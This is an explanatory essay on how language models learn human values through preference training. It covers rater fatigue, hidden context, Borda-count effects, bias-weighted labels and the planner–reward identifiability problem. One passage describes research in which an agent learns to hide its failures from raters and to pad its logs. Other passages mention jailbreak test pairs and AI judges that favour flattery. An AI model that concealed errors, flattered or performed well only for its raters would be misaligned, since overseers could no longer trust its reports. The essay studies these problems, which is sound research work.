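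When the researchers held the emotion-related feature at a high level, the share of feelings in one model's lists rose by 9.4 percentage points. A similar change to a social feature raised the share of social answers by 14.7 points. Neither feature was specific to one kind of content, and forcing them on did not make the model mention feelings at the right moments. The experiment shows that such information can affect the model's output, but not that the model normally uses it as people do.

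Models that also take images have a related difficulty with details that a sentence only implies. A sentence about an egg in a frying pan, for example, implies a different shape from a sentence about an egg in a carton, even if neither mentions shape. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* reports four experiments in which models were sensitive to implied color and shape, but not to implied size, orientation or volume. Even their sensitivity to color and shape could not fully account for how people responded.

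A model could also correctly say that "stop overthinking it" might hurt, yet still write those words to the panicking user from the start of the report, because nothing prompted it to consider how the user would feel. Raters could correct this by preferring gentler replies, even if they couldn't explain why. Preference training may then teach the model when to use knowledge it already has.

Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that language models list few feelings because they learn to predict text, but the cause is unclear. They tested models that companies had already trained to act as assistants, and this training may favor neutral definitions over personal associations. Larger models did no better, which suggests that size alone will not fix the problem. Different training could still change the result, and newer models have already replaced the leading ones in the study.

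### Whether values come from language or instinct

How much all this matters depends partly on where human values come from. According to one hypothesis, they are mainly linguistic concepts. Children hear people call some acts fair and others cruel, and learn to predict which word fits. Praise and punishment attach good or bad feelings to the words, and these feelings then spread to related ideas. Innate drives such as hunger still affect behavior, but are only loosely connected to values such as honesty.

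If this hypothesis is right, a model that reads what people have written about fairness is learning from much the same material as a child. It could acquire human-like value concepts without feeling anything, and developers would mainly have to make it act on them. The hypothesis also explains why people from different cultures have different values and why a persuasive book can change someone's mind. But it is speculative, and it doesn't explain as well why some social reactions appear to need so little teaching.

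Byrnes (2026), in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, puts more weight on those reactions. He divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts out knowing almost nothing, and a "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and follows rules set by the genes. In his view, the Steering Subsystem contains innate reactions and drives that lead to compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and a sense of justice.

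This theory has its own grounding problem. Genes cannot specify which pattern of activity in the cortex will represent a friend in pain, because the cortex has to learn about friends first. The innate part therefore needs some way to detect when a learned thought calls for compassion. Byrnes sketches how this might work, but his account is not established.

If values are mostly verbal, a learner that has only text has most of what it needs to learn them. If values instead grow from innate reactions, text mainly records the results of those reactions in situations people have already written about. A model could then describe compassion well in familiar cases but go wrong in a new one, where a person would feel something first and find words for it afterward.

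The patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage fit the second view better. They seemed to know the rules about harm but gave unusual answers when the rules conflicted, apparently because they felt less horror. This does not show that a learner needs to feel horror to predict other people's answers, because a language model can draw on what thousands of people with normal emotions have said about such conflicts, which neither the patients nor the comparison groups did.

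The views are also partly compatible. An innate reaction to a crying child may give people a reason to care about cruelty, while language teaches them that a law or an insult can be cruel too. In that case, a model would learn much from text about what people consider cruel, but less about why the innate reaction matters so much to them.

### Knowing values and being moved by them

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thinks GPT-4 had already made an important part of the problem look easier than some researchers had expected. He is responding to Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, who had long warned that human wishes contain many unstated conditions. In Yudkowsky's example, a man wishes for his mother to be farther from the center of a burning building, and a genie grants the wish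 by throwing her out of it.

According to Barnett, GPT-4 usually did what people meant when they made ordinary requests, and it could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, at least in text. It also gave its judgments openly when asked, so developers could use them to measure how good an outcome is. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

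In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have difficulty modeling people accurately. His concern was making the system's preferences reflect human values, and knowledge that helps it predict people is not enough to do this. Human values are complex, which makes the task harder because there is more to get right.

MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, compares this with human evolution. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this does not lead them to reject contraceptives. Similarly, a system could understand exactly what its developers wanted without being inclined to do it.

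Barnett answers that MIRI's researchers had said it was difficult both to specify human values and to make a system pursue them. If language models have made the first task easier, he thinks those researchers should be somewhat more optimistic, even if the second remains unsolved. This limited claim seems right, because a developer who can ask a model whether a plan would hurt anyone is in a better position than one who has to write a formula for harm.

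It is harder to say how much better. Before language models, a developer could have phoned a thoughtful person and asked which outcomes were good, and nobody thinks this would have solved the alignment problem. A language model has advantages over that person, since it can read a long plan and answer thousands of questions about it. But the system that makes the plan still has to act on the answers, and it may find plans that the model mistakenly rates as good.

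Barnett also doubts that current models merely understand morality. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4's ethical behavior might be "fake" but finds it more plausible that training really shaped how the model behaves in general. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the more limited argument that models learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early, so training can connect their motivations to those concepts. Natural selection could not do the same with genetic fitness, because early humans had no concept of it.

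Both are reasons to think that knowledge of values makes good motivation more likely, but neither shows that a particular model is well motivated. A model might behave well in ordinary conversations because it cares about people or because it has learned what its developers reward. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* describes a similar disagreement about future AI. One side expects powerful systems to pursue their goals ruthlessly, while the other points out that people and language models can behave otherwise.

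Evidence about hidden sensation and feeling bears more directly on what a model learns about people's feelings than on how it uses what it learns. If a model cannot predict that a remark will humiliate someone, better examples may help. If it can predict the humiliation but does not take it into account when choosing its words, developers need to change how it uses what it has learned. If it takes the humiliation into account and makes the remark anyway, teaching it more about how people feel could make it better at hurting them.

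## How hidden influences on raters enter a preference model

Preference training can teach a model when to use what it knows about people's feelings, but only if raters' choices reflect the right things. A rater at the end of a long shift may prefer a short reply she would have rejected that morning. The dataset records her choice but not her exhaustion, so the preference model has to treat the choice as information about the replies.

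### Rested and tired raters

Let s stand for a rater's state, and r(A|s) for the score that reply A has for a rater in that state. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each state separately:

P(A over B | s) = σ(r(A|s) − r(B|s))

The preference model never receives s. Its training data reflect only the average of these probabilities, weighted by each state's share of the labels. Training fits one score to each reply so that the difference between the scores reproduces that average.

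Suppose raters compare a long, careful reply A with a short reply B. Rested raters, who give 70 percent of the labels, prefer A by 0.5. Tired raters, who give the other 30 percent, prefer B by 1.5.

| Rater state | Share of labels | A's lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 70% | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Tired | 30% | −1.5 | 18.2% |
| Fitted model | 100% | −0.04 | 49.0% |

The last row follows from 0.7 × 0.622 + 0.3 × 0.182 = 0.490. To predict that people choose A 49 percent of the time, the model has to score B 0.04 higher than A. This small difference reverses the ranking, even though most of the labels came from raters who favor A. The nearly equal scores also match neither group's preferences, since rested raters prefer A and tired raters clearly prefer B.

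The fitted lead differs from the average of the two leads, which is 0.10 in B's favor, and the gap grows when one group feels strongly. If B led by 5 for tired raters, the average lead would be 1.15 in B's favor, but the fitted lead would be only 0.25. It would stay small because tired raters already chose B 82 percent of the time, and that share can rise only to 100 percent. We can therefore learn much less from choices about how strongly people feel than about which reply they prefer.

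Nothing in the formula makes the tired raters wrong. Some users are tired too, and may really be better off with the short reply.

### When more labels help

Collecting more labels would not restore A's lead, and it would make the developer more confident in a ranking that rested raters would reject. With 1,000 labels, the share of raters choosing A has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so A might come out ahead by luck. With 100,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, which puts 49.0 percent about six standard errors below an even split.

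More labels do help when hidden influences push in both directions. Suppose A leads by 0.5, but a passing mood adds 1 to its lead in half of the labels and subtracts 1 in the other half. Raters then choose A about 60 percent of the time instead of 62, and the fitted lead is 0.40. The ranking is right, and more labels make it more certain, but the fitted lead stays too small however many labels the developer collects. Random label errors similarly shrank the reward margin in Wu's experiments.

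Raters may also share an influence, for example because they work for the same contractor, on the same schedule, with the same upsetting material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey research to estimate how many independent raters such a workforce is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of raters, n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is about 48. Hiring ten times as many people into the same five groups would raise it only to about 50. The value of 0.1 is an illustration, because nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

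Correlation between raters makes the average less reliable without pushing it in any particular direction. If everyone labels during the same bad week, that week can skew the whole dataset, even if raters' moods would have balanced out over a year. An influence that always pushes ratings the same way biases the average even when raters are completely independent.

### Preference training as a vote

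A rater's state is one example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects the labels but does not reach the preference model. Other examples are the rater's identity, the instructions she was following and the day of the week.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, standard preference training ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and a dataset in which every pair of replies is equally common.

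A numerical example from their proof shows how odd the result can be. Its three options could be replies to the panicking user: A offers a breathing exercise, B offers general reassurance and C offers a polite sentence or two. The numbers below give each reply's value to three groups of raters, and each rater picks the reply she values more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
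| Value to 30% of raters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of raters | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has by far the highest average value, and 60 percent of raters prefer it to each of the other two, but the preference model gives B the highest score. B loses to A, but it beats C 90 percent of the time, which raises its average win rate above A's. If the developer had never generated C, the model would have ranked A first. A reply's score therefore depends partly on which other replies are in the dataset.

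The Borda count also gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from wealthier families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. A minority need that information to know whether they can afford college. Preference training follows the majority, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The researchers concede that giving strong preferences more weight is also risky, because a small group with extreme preferences could then dominate.

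A better algorithm cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose reply A is worth 0 to everyone, while reply B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of 1. If B were instead worth 1 and −3 to those two groups, its average would be −1. Half of the raters choose B in both cases, so the labels are the same, even though B is better than A on average only in the first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a condition under which the ranking matches average value. Roughly, the hidden influence has to vary in the same way for every reply and independently across replies. Ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but fatigue that makes long replies look worse does not, because it affects long replies more than short ones.

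Researchers also cannot identify hidden types of raters from comparisons of two replies and need rankings of at least three, according to a result that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) describe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings for their preference model but split them into pairs.

In one experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used Bai and colleagues' dataset, in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion, so that a model could not guess the criterion from the prompt. They then tested preference models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one.

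A model trained on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful reply in 3.7 percent of pairs. One trained on the helpfulness labels did so in 52.4 percent, and one trained on the mixture in 25.1 percent. The researchers also trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. Replies that were helpful but harmful tended to get a wide range. When the researchers ranked replies by the low end of the range, the harmful reply was preferred in only 13.4 percent of pairs, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. So a preference model can sometimes show that something unrecorded affected the labels without identifying what it was. This was a favorable case, though, because the two criteria conflicted sharply and each determined about half of the labels.

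### What raters cannot see

The rater may also lack information. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) were the first to formally analyze RLHF with raters who see only part of what a system did. In their model, the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever option seems better given that belief.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer and is rated by someone who reads a log of its work. The agent can run commands in a way that hides error messages, so if the log has no message about a program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. If raters seldom suspect that errors are hidden, they give better ratings to logs without errors, and training teaches the agent to hide its failures. They call this deceptive inflation because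 the agent's work looks better than it is.

Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally prints no message, a suspicious rater may assume that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to produce long logs that prove it did the work, although the user would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

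They proved that if raters' limited view leads RLHF to a truly inferior policy, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.

Telling the learner what raters could see helps in some cases. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounted for this, using a simulated rater in four small test cases. The ordinary version never found the best policy, while the adjusted one found it in three cases, once by luck. In practice, a developer would have to know what each rater believed about events the rater did not see, which is much harder to find out than what was on the rater's screen. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) builds on this work for evaluators who lack the time to check everything an agent did.

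The same gap exists in ordinary conversation. A rater who compares replies to a panicking user never sees how the user reacts, so training rewards replies that look calming to an observer.

### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters' working conditions bias their choices in one direction. They hypothesize that prolonged distress makes raters prefer replies that immediately validate the user's feelings, mirror the user's emotions and put off advice. Journalists and researchers have documented that content moderators and related data workers read large amounts of violent and abusive material, often with low pay and little support. Some of these workers may also compare chatbot replies, and the comparisons themselves can involve suicide or abuse.

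Their arithmetic shows how a modest effect on raters could grow. If distress affects 20 percent of labels and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating reply in those cases, it raises the overall chance by 3 points. An even split becomes 53 to 47, and the preference model scores the validating reply 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning can then enlarge the effect. In theory, it multiplies the odds of producing the validating reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. The odds rise by 13 percent when λ is 1 and more than triple when λ is 0.1.

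These inputs are illustrations, and the paper reports no results. Its evidence of distress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, and little is known publicly about people who rank replies. It also relies partly on the same theory as the disgust experiments, and large replications of those experiments found little or no effect. Nobody has shown that prolonged distress changes raters' preference labels.

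The hypothesis does make five predictions that could prove wrong. The most direct is that raters come to prefer validating replies more as they see more disturbing material. Only someone with a company's internal records could check this. The other predictions concern the finished models:

- The extra validation should appear mainly in replies to distressed or lonely users.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
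- Affected models should spend more of a reply validating feelings and less of it redirecting the user to advice or resources.
- When a message could call for either a safety refusal or emotional support, affected models should refuse less often.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit with 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. It would measure features such as how early in a reply the first validating sentence comes. Their planned pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the measurements are reliable. It could not show that rater state caused any differences, partly because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for one of those stages. Even a clear difference between commercial models might only mean that one company wanted a warmer tone.

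If the effect exists, ordinary tests of preference models will probably miss it, because they compare a model's predictions with labels held back from training. Those labels usually come from the same raters and conditions as the training labels.

Outsiders seldom have the information to look for such effects. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. Only 29 gave the number of human raters, and 91 percent did not name any specific group whose values the system should follow. The count of 29 is uncertain because the reviewers' agreement about rater numbers was barely better than chance, and the count contradicts their statement that 77 percent of papers with human raters omitted the number. Some of the 94 papers had no raters of their own to count because they used AI judges or existing datasets.

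*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025, found that reporting had clearly improved. Papers now often describe how raters were recruited and how much they labeled, but give much less detail about training, pay and location. The audit recommends that every paper report such details. A paper could include all of them and still omit how many hours into a shift a rater gave each label.

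### Length, lists and flattery

Some distortions show up in the text of the replies, so researchers can measure them without records about raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. To add jargon, for example, it turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each of 100 pairs of replies per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four preference models and three general-purpose AI models acting as judges.

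The four preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because raters also disagree with one another. The rate was above 50 percent for jargon and for vagueness, where the models favored the exaggerated replies much more than people did. It was only about 15 percent for lists, because people favored lists too.

People chose the flattering reply about 50 percent of the time, and the preference models chose it about as often. The AI judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time. A company that replaces human raters with AI judges to escape human weaknesses could therefore end up with more flattery.

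The tendency to prefer features such as jargon and lists was much weaker in the training data than in the models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind the four preference models. When only one reply in a pair contained jargon, that reply was preferred 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for lists. In the rewritten pairs, replies with more of a feature were slightly less preferred by humans (an average correlation of −0.12) but received higher scores from a preference model (0.36).

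A likely explanation is that jargon and good answers often occur together in ordinary replies. Raters may have chosen an expert answer for its content, and the model learned to reward its vocabulary. The same ambiguity exists between sympathy and length. This explanation requires no hidden feeling or fatigue in the rater, so a biased preference model is not by itself evidence of biased raters.

The remedy also resembles the one for length and sympathy. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the exaggerated reply was labeled the worse one. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with little change on a general test of preference models. The improvement is partial, and developers can make such pairs only for features that somebody has already noticed.

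Biases can also return after a developer has corrected for them. A judge might overrate warm replies to medical questions and underrate warm replies to legal questions by the same amount. In an even mixture of the two, the errors cancel and the judge looks accurate. If the developer then collects extra labels on medical questions because the preference model is least certain there, the errors no longer cancel. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed this problem for AI judges in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, and the same arithmetic applies to people.

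Their method estimates how a judge deviates from human preferences and uses this estimate when choosing which pairs to label. They tested it with 17 AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. It reduced the loss from acting on the wrong scores by 29.1 percent, compared with a similar method that ignored the judge's deviations when choosing pairs. The method needs some trusted human labels to measure the judge against. It is less clear what could replace those labels when the hidden influences are on people.

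### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, proposed in May 2026 that a developer should trust some labels less than others. Many versions of the Bradley-Terry formula include a number β, often called the rationality parameter:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

When β is large, the rater nearly always picks the reply with the higher score. When β is 0, she might as well toss a coin, and her label carries no information about the scores. Developers usually give every label the same β. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it for each label:

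β = σ(k(θ − D))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, β is 0.95 for a label with a D of 0.2 and 0.05 for a label with a D of 0.8.

The judge looks at both the question and the answer the rater chose. In one well-known problem, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A method that discounted every label on this question would lose the correct answers too. Horter and colleagues give those answers extra weight.

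The researchers tested the idea on about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. To simulate biased raters, the researchers labeled the wrong answer as preferred more often than the right one. They then trained a preference model on these labels and used it to train a small language model. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4 percent of the test questions correctly.

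| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, same β for all labels | Correct answers, β varied by label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The formula explains the fall to 1.8 percent. When three labels out of four favor the wrong answer, the fitted scores put it ahead by 1.1/β. Choosing a different fixed β changes the size of this lead but never reverses it, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward whichever answer scores higher. For the correct answer to score higher, its one label has to count for more than the three biased labels together. Letting β vary between labels can achieve this, but it becomes harder as the number of biased labels grows.

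The gains depended heavily on how accurately the judge recognized each bias. Varying β raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognized with more than 85 percent accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55 percent. The researchers had also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to correct the judge where its answers tended to be backward.

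These results are impressive for errors that a judge can recognize from the question and the chosen answer, such as a choice in the Linda problem that violates probability theory. But there is no correct answer when a rater chooses between a warm reply and a brisk one. A rested rater who values brevity and a tired one who wants to finish could both choose the brisk reply, and an AI judge that saw only the replies and the label would have to give both raters the same weight.

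## Telling values apart from errors of judgment

If a developer could record every hidden influence on a rater, including fatigue, nausea and the order in which she read the replies, the developer could predict what she would choose when rested and when tired. The developer would still have to decide which choice to learn from. Giving less weight to labels from the end of a shift assumes that tiredness makes people misjudge replies. Tiredness might instead make them want something different, such as a shorter answer, and the records would look the same in both cases.

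Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) put this problem in mathematical form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They asked whether a learner could work out what a person wants if it already had a complete and accurate description of what that person would do in every situation, so that more observation would not help.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner p turns the reward function into behavior, and contains all the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. Her policy π is the complete list of what she would do:

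p(R) = π

The learner is given π and has to find both p and R. This is like being told that two numbers add up to 10 and having to work out the first one.

Take a rater who always chooses a warm reply over a blunt one. At least three combinations of planner and reward fit her behavior.

| Planner | Reward for warm reply | Reward for blunt reply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Warm |
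| Anti-rational: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Warm |
| Indifferent: picks the warm reply whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Warm |

A chatbot designed to please her would write warm replies under the rational explanation and blunt ones under the anti-rational explanation. Under the indifferent explanation, it would have no reason to prefer either. Collecting more of her choices would not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover them. Any reward function can be made to fit any behavior by pairing it with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy.

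The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about a system's regret, the difference between the best result it could have achieved and its actual result. If the system assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever it does, there is some reward function that fits the person's behavior and for which its regret would be at least half the maximum possible.

Opposite values can explain the same act even without the absurd assumption that raters pick whatever they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls. Two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her choice. She may want to win money and have judged from the odds that Bob's hand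 is weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens.

Most observers would settle the question by watching Alice play when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that interpreting her behavior this way already requires many assumptions about how people work. They also consider looking inside her head. If Alice's brain calculated the odds of winning from the cards and she made her call because they were above one half, she would seem to want money. But this works only if the observer knows that a particular brain signal stands for those odds. Measurements of hidden processing can therefore narrow down the explanations only after someone has interpreted them.

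### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They prove that the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. A program can run the simplest combination of planner and reward to obtain the policy, then use a little more code to wrap that policy in a planner that ignores rewards. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations take little code, as they do in ordinary languages.

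Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify how strongly each bias affects each judgment and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to distinguish biases from values, and people disagree about which is which.

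This part of the argument is weaker. If brains really do contain something like goals and an imperfect planner, a sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate human behavior. A similar argument would count against physics. Physicists don't give up on simple laws just because they could describe the universe as an empty starting point plus one law that lists everything that ever happens. The division matters more for values than for physics, though, because an AI system should serve a person's reward function and make up for the flaws in her planner, and a system that confuses the two will serve the flaws.

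We can rule out the anti-rational explanation by adding one assumption, such as that people tend to get what they want more often than its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They still see hope for value learning, because people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must share many normative assumptions. The remaining difficulty is with explanations that reasonable people disagree about.

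### A misperception or a value

A juror might judge the doughnut-shop gunman more harshly because she saw the shooting in slow motion. If she wants to punish deliberate killing, and the replay made the shooting look more deliberate than it was, a learner should discount her verdict. If the replay instead showed her something she cares about and would have missed at full speed, such as the gunman steadying his hand, the learner should prefer her slow-motion verdict to the one she would have reached at full speed.

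Part of a juror's judgment can be checked. As *Time and video speed perception* explains, an event's real duration is the length of the clip multiplied by its speed. An eight-second clip at quarter speed shows two seconds of action, so a juror who thinks the gunman had eight seconds is wrong. But viewers in the experiments by Caruso and colleagues felt that the actor had more time in slow motion even when they knew the real duration. A juror who knows that the gunman had two seconds may be mistaken about how quickly people can form an intention, which psychologists could test. She may also hold the moral opinion that two seconds is long enough to make him fully responsible.

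Full speed is not obviously the right standard, because slow motion might help referees even if it misleads jurors. Mather and Breivik found that elite soccer officials distinguished moderate from severe offenses more easily in slow motion, and suggest that the sport could relax its limits on slow replays.

Activists sometimes try to turn people against a practice by showing them pictures of it. *Normative ethics, conversion, and pictures as tools of moral persuasion* (2012) gives a qualified defense of this tactic against the worry that pictures distort moral judgment. Someone who turns against a practice after seeing it may be overreacting to blood, or may have understood for the first time what the practice involves. If the developer of a system that learns human values treated every such change of mind as a bias, the system would never learn from viewers who had come to understand the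 practice.

Horter and colleagues had to take a position on this when they gave less weight to labels that an AI judge classified as biased. They assume that people have true preferences, which biases can hide. One bias they discuss is people's tendency to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. This may be a mistake for someone who makes hundreds of small bets. But a woman who would be more upset to lose her grandmother's ring than pleased to receive another of the same price may just love the ring. The AI judge's criteria for bias become part of the normative assumptions of a system trained this way.

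Judgments of beauty differ from a juror's verdict because the viewer's response may itself be what she values. A painter can make a flat panel seem to have carved folds by shading it to fit viewers' assumption that light comes from above. A viewer who admires the folds is wrong about the panel's shape, but she isn't wrong to enjoy the effect, and a system that corrected for the illusion would remove what she likes. A juror's verdict is about the gunman, so an illusion about the gunman can make it wrong. No list of hidden processes could separate errors from values, because the same process may cause an error in one judgment and produce what the person values in another. Judgments of beauty can still go wrong in other ways. A viewer who finds a painting dull when she is exhausted may decide the next day that she didn't give it a chance.

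Telling values apart from errors matters most when a system can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative ads and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. A system that treats every choice as evidence of what people value has no reason to avoid causing errors of judgment.

### How far the comparison with vision holds

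In *The Visual Guide to Morality*, Schein, Hester and Gray (2016) suggest that vision may be the best analogy for moral judgment. Both feel automatic, durable and objective, but both vary with biology, culture and situation. They think this is because both combine more basic ingredients in flexible ways. The analogy fits much of the evidence about hidden processing, since people seldom notice what shapes either kind of judgment. But it concerns how people reach their judgments, and moral judgment could work like vision even if only visual judgments can be correct or incorrect.

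Vision and value learning also have similar mathematics. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes learning a reward from behavior as an inverse problem, and early vision is another. The planner p maps a reward R to behavior, much as the optics A map a scene z to an image. Both inverse problems are ill-posed, and people solve both with priors that they mostly cannot state.

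However, vision researchers know from physics what image any given scene would produce, so they only have to infer the scene. A value learner has to infer both the reward and the planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior, which is why every possible reward can fit. Similarly, a vision program that could assume any laws of optics could explain a photograph of a cup as a photograph of an elephant.

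Answers in vision are also much easier to check than answers about values. If a program estimates that a cup is nine centimeters tall, someone can measure the cup. Touch provides a similar check, as in the experiments by Adams and colleagues. Early vision programs failed in ways that anyone could see, so researchers knew that something was missing long before they knew what it was. If a system infers that a juror cares more about mercy than her verdicts suggest, nobody can measure her concern for mercy directly. Researchers can ask her, ask people who know her, or see how she judges other cases, but these checks all rely on more human judgments, which may also contain errors.

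The contrast is not absolute. Many value judgments include factual claims that researchers can test, such as that a reply will calm a panicking user. Some visual judgments have no outside check, since no instrument can show that a starfish is the odd one out beside a fox and a cat. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored their models against the majority of people, which made sense because they wanted the models to group things as people do. Matching people is often a good aim for value learning too, but it is less useful when people's choices may be mistaken, and developers most need a check in those cases.

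The history of computer vision is therefore good evidence that machines can learn assumptions nobody has written down, but much weaker evidence that developers will notice when a machine has learned the wrong assumptions about values.

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If researchers know what someone wants in some tasks, they can learn what mistakes she tends to make and allow for them when inferring what she wants in others. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* with a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A system that assumed she planned well might infer that she enjoys working late, while one that had seen her underestimate how long other tasks take could infer that she wanted to finish on time.

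Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated people, whose goals they could set exactly. These simulated people moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were shortsighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,000 examples with known rewards to learn how a simulated person planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 other examples. They calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it planned using the inferred rewards.

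| How the learner modeled the planner | Share of available reward, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be rational with random errors | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learned without known goals, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Learned without known goals or a rational starting point | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row had no normative assumption, and its inferences about rewards were almost worthless. Yet it predicted behavior better than the others did. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, it predicted 72.4 percent of moves in new grids, compared with 62.0 percent for the learner trained with known goals. This demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point in practice, because a developer who chose between these learners by how well they predicted behavior would have picked the one that was worst at inferring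 rewards.

Learning the planner with a neural network also introduced errors. For a perfect planner, an exact mathematical model of rationality recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the neural network trained on known goals. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this may no longer be true.

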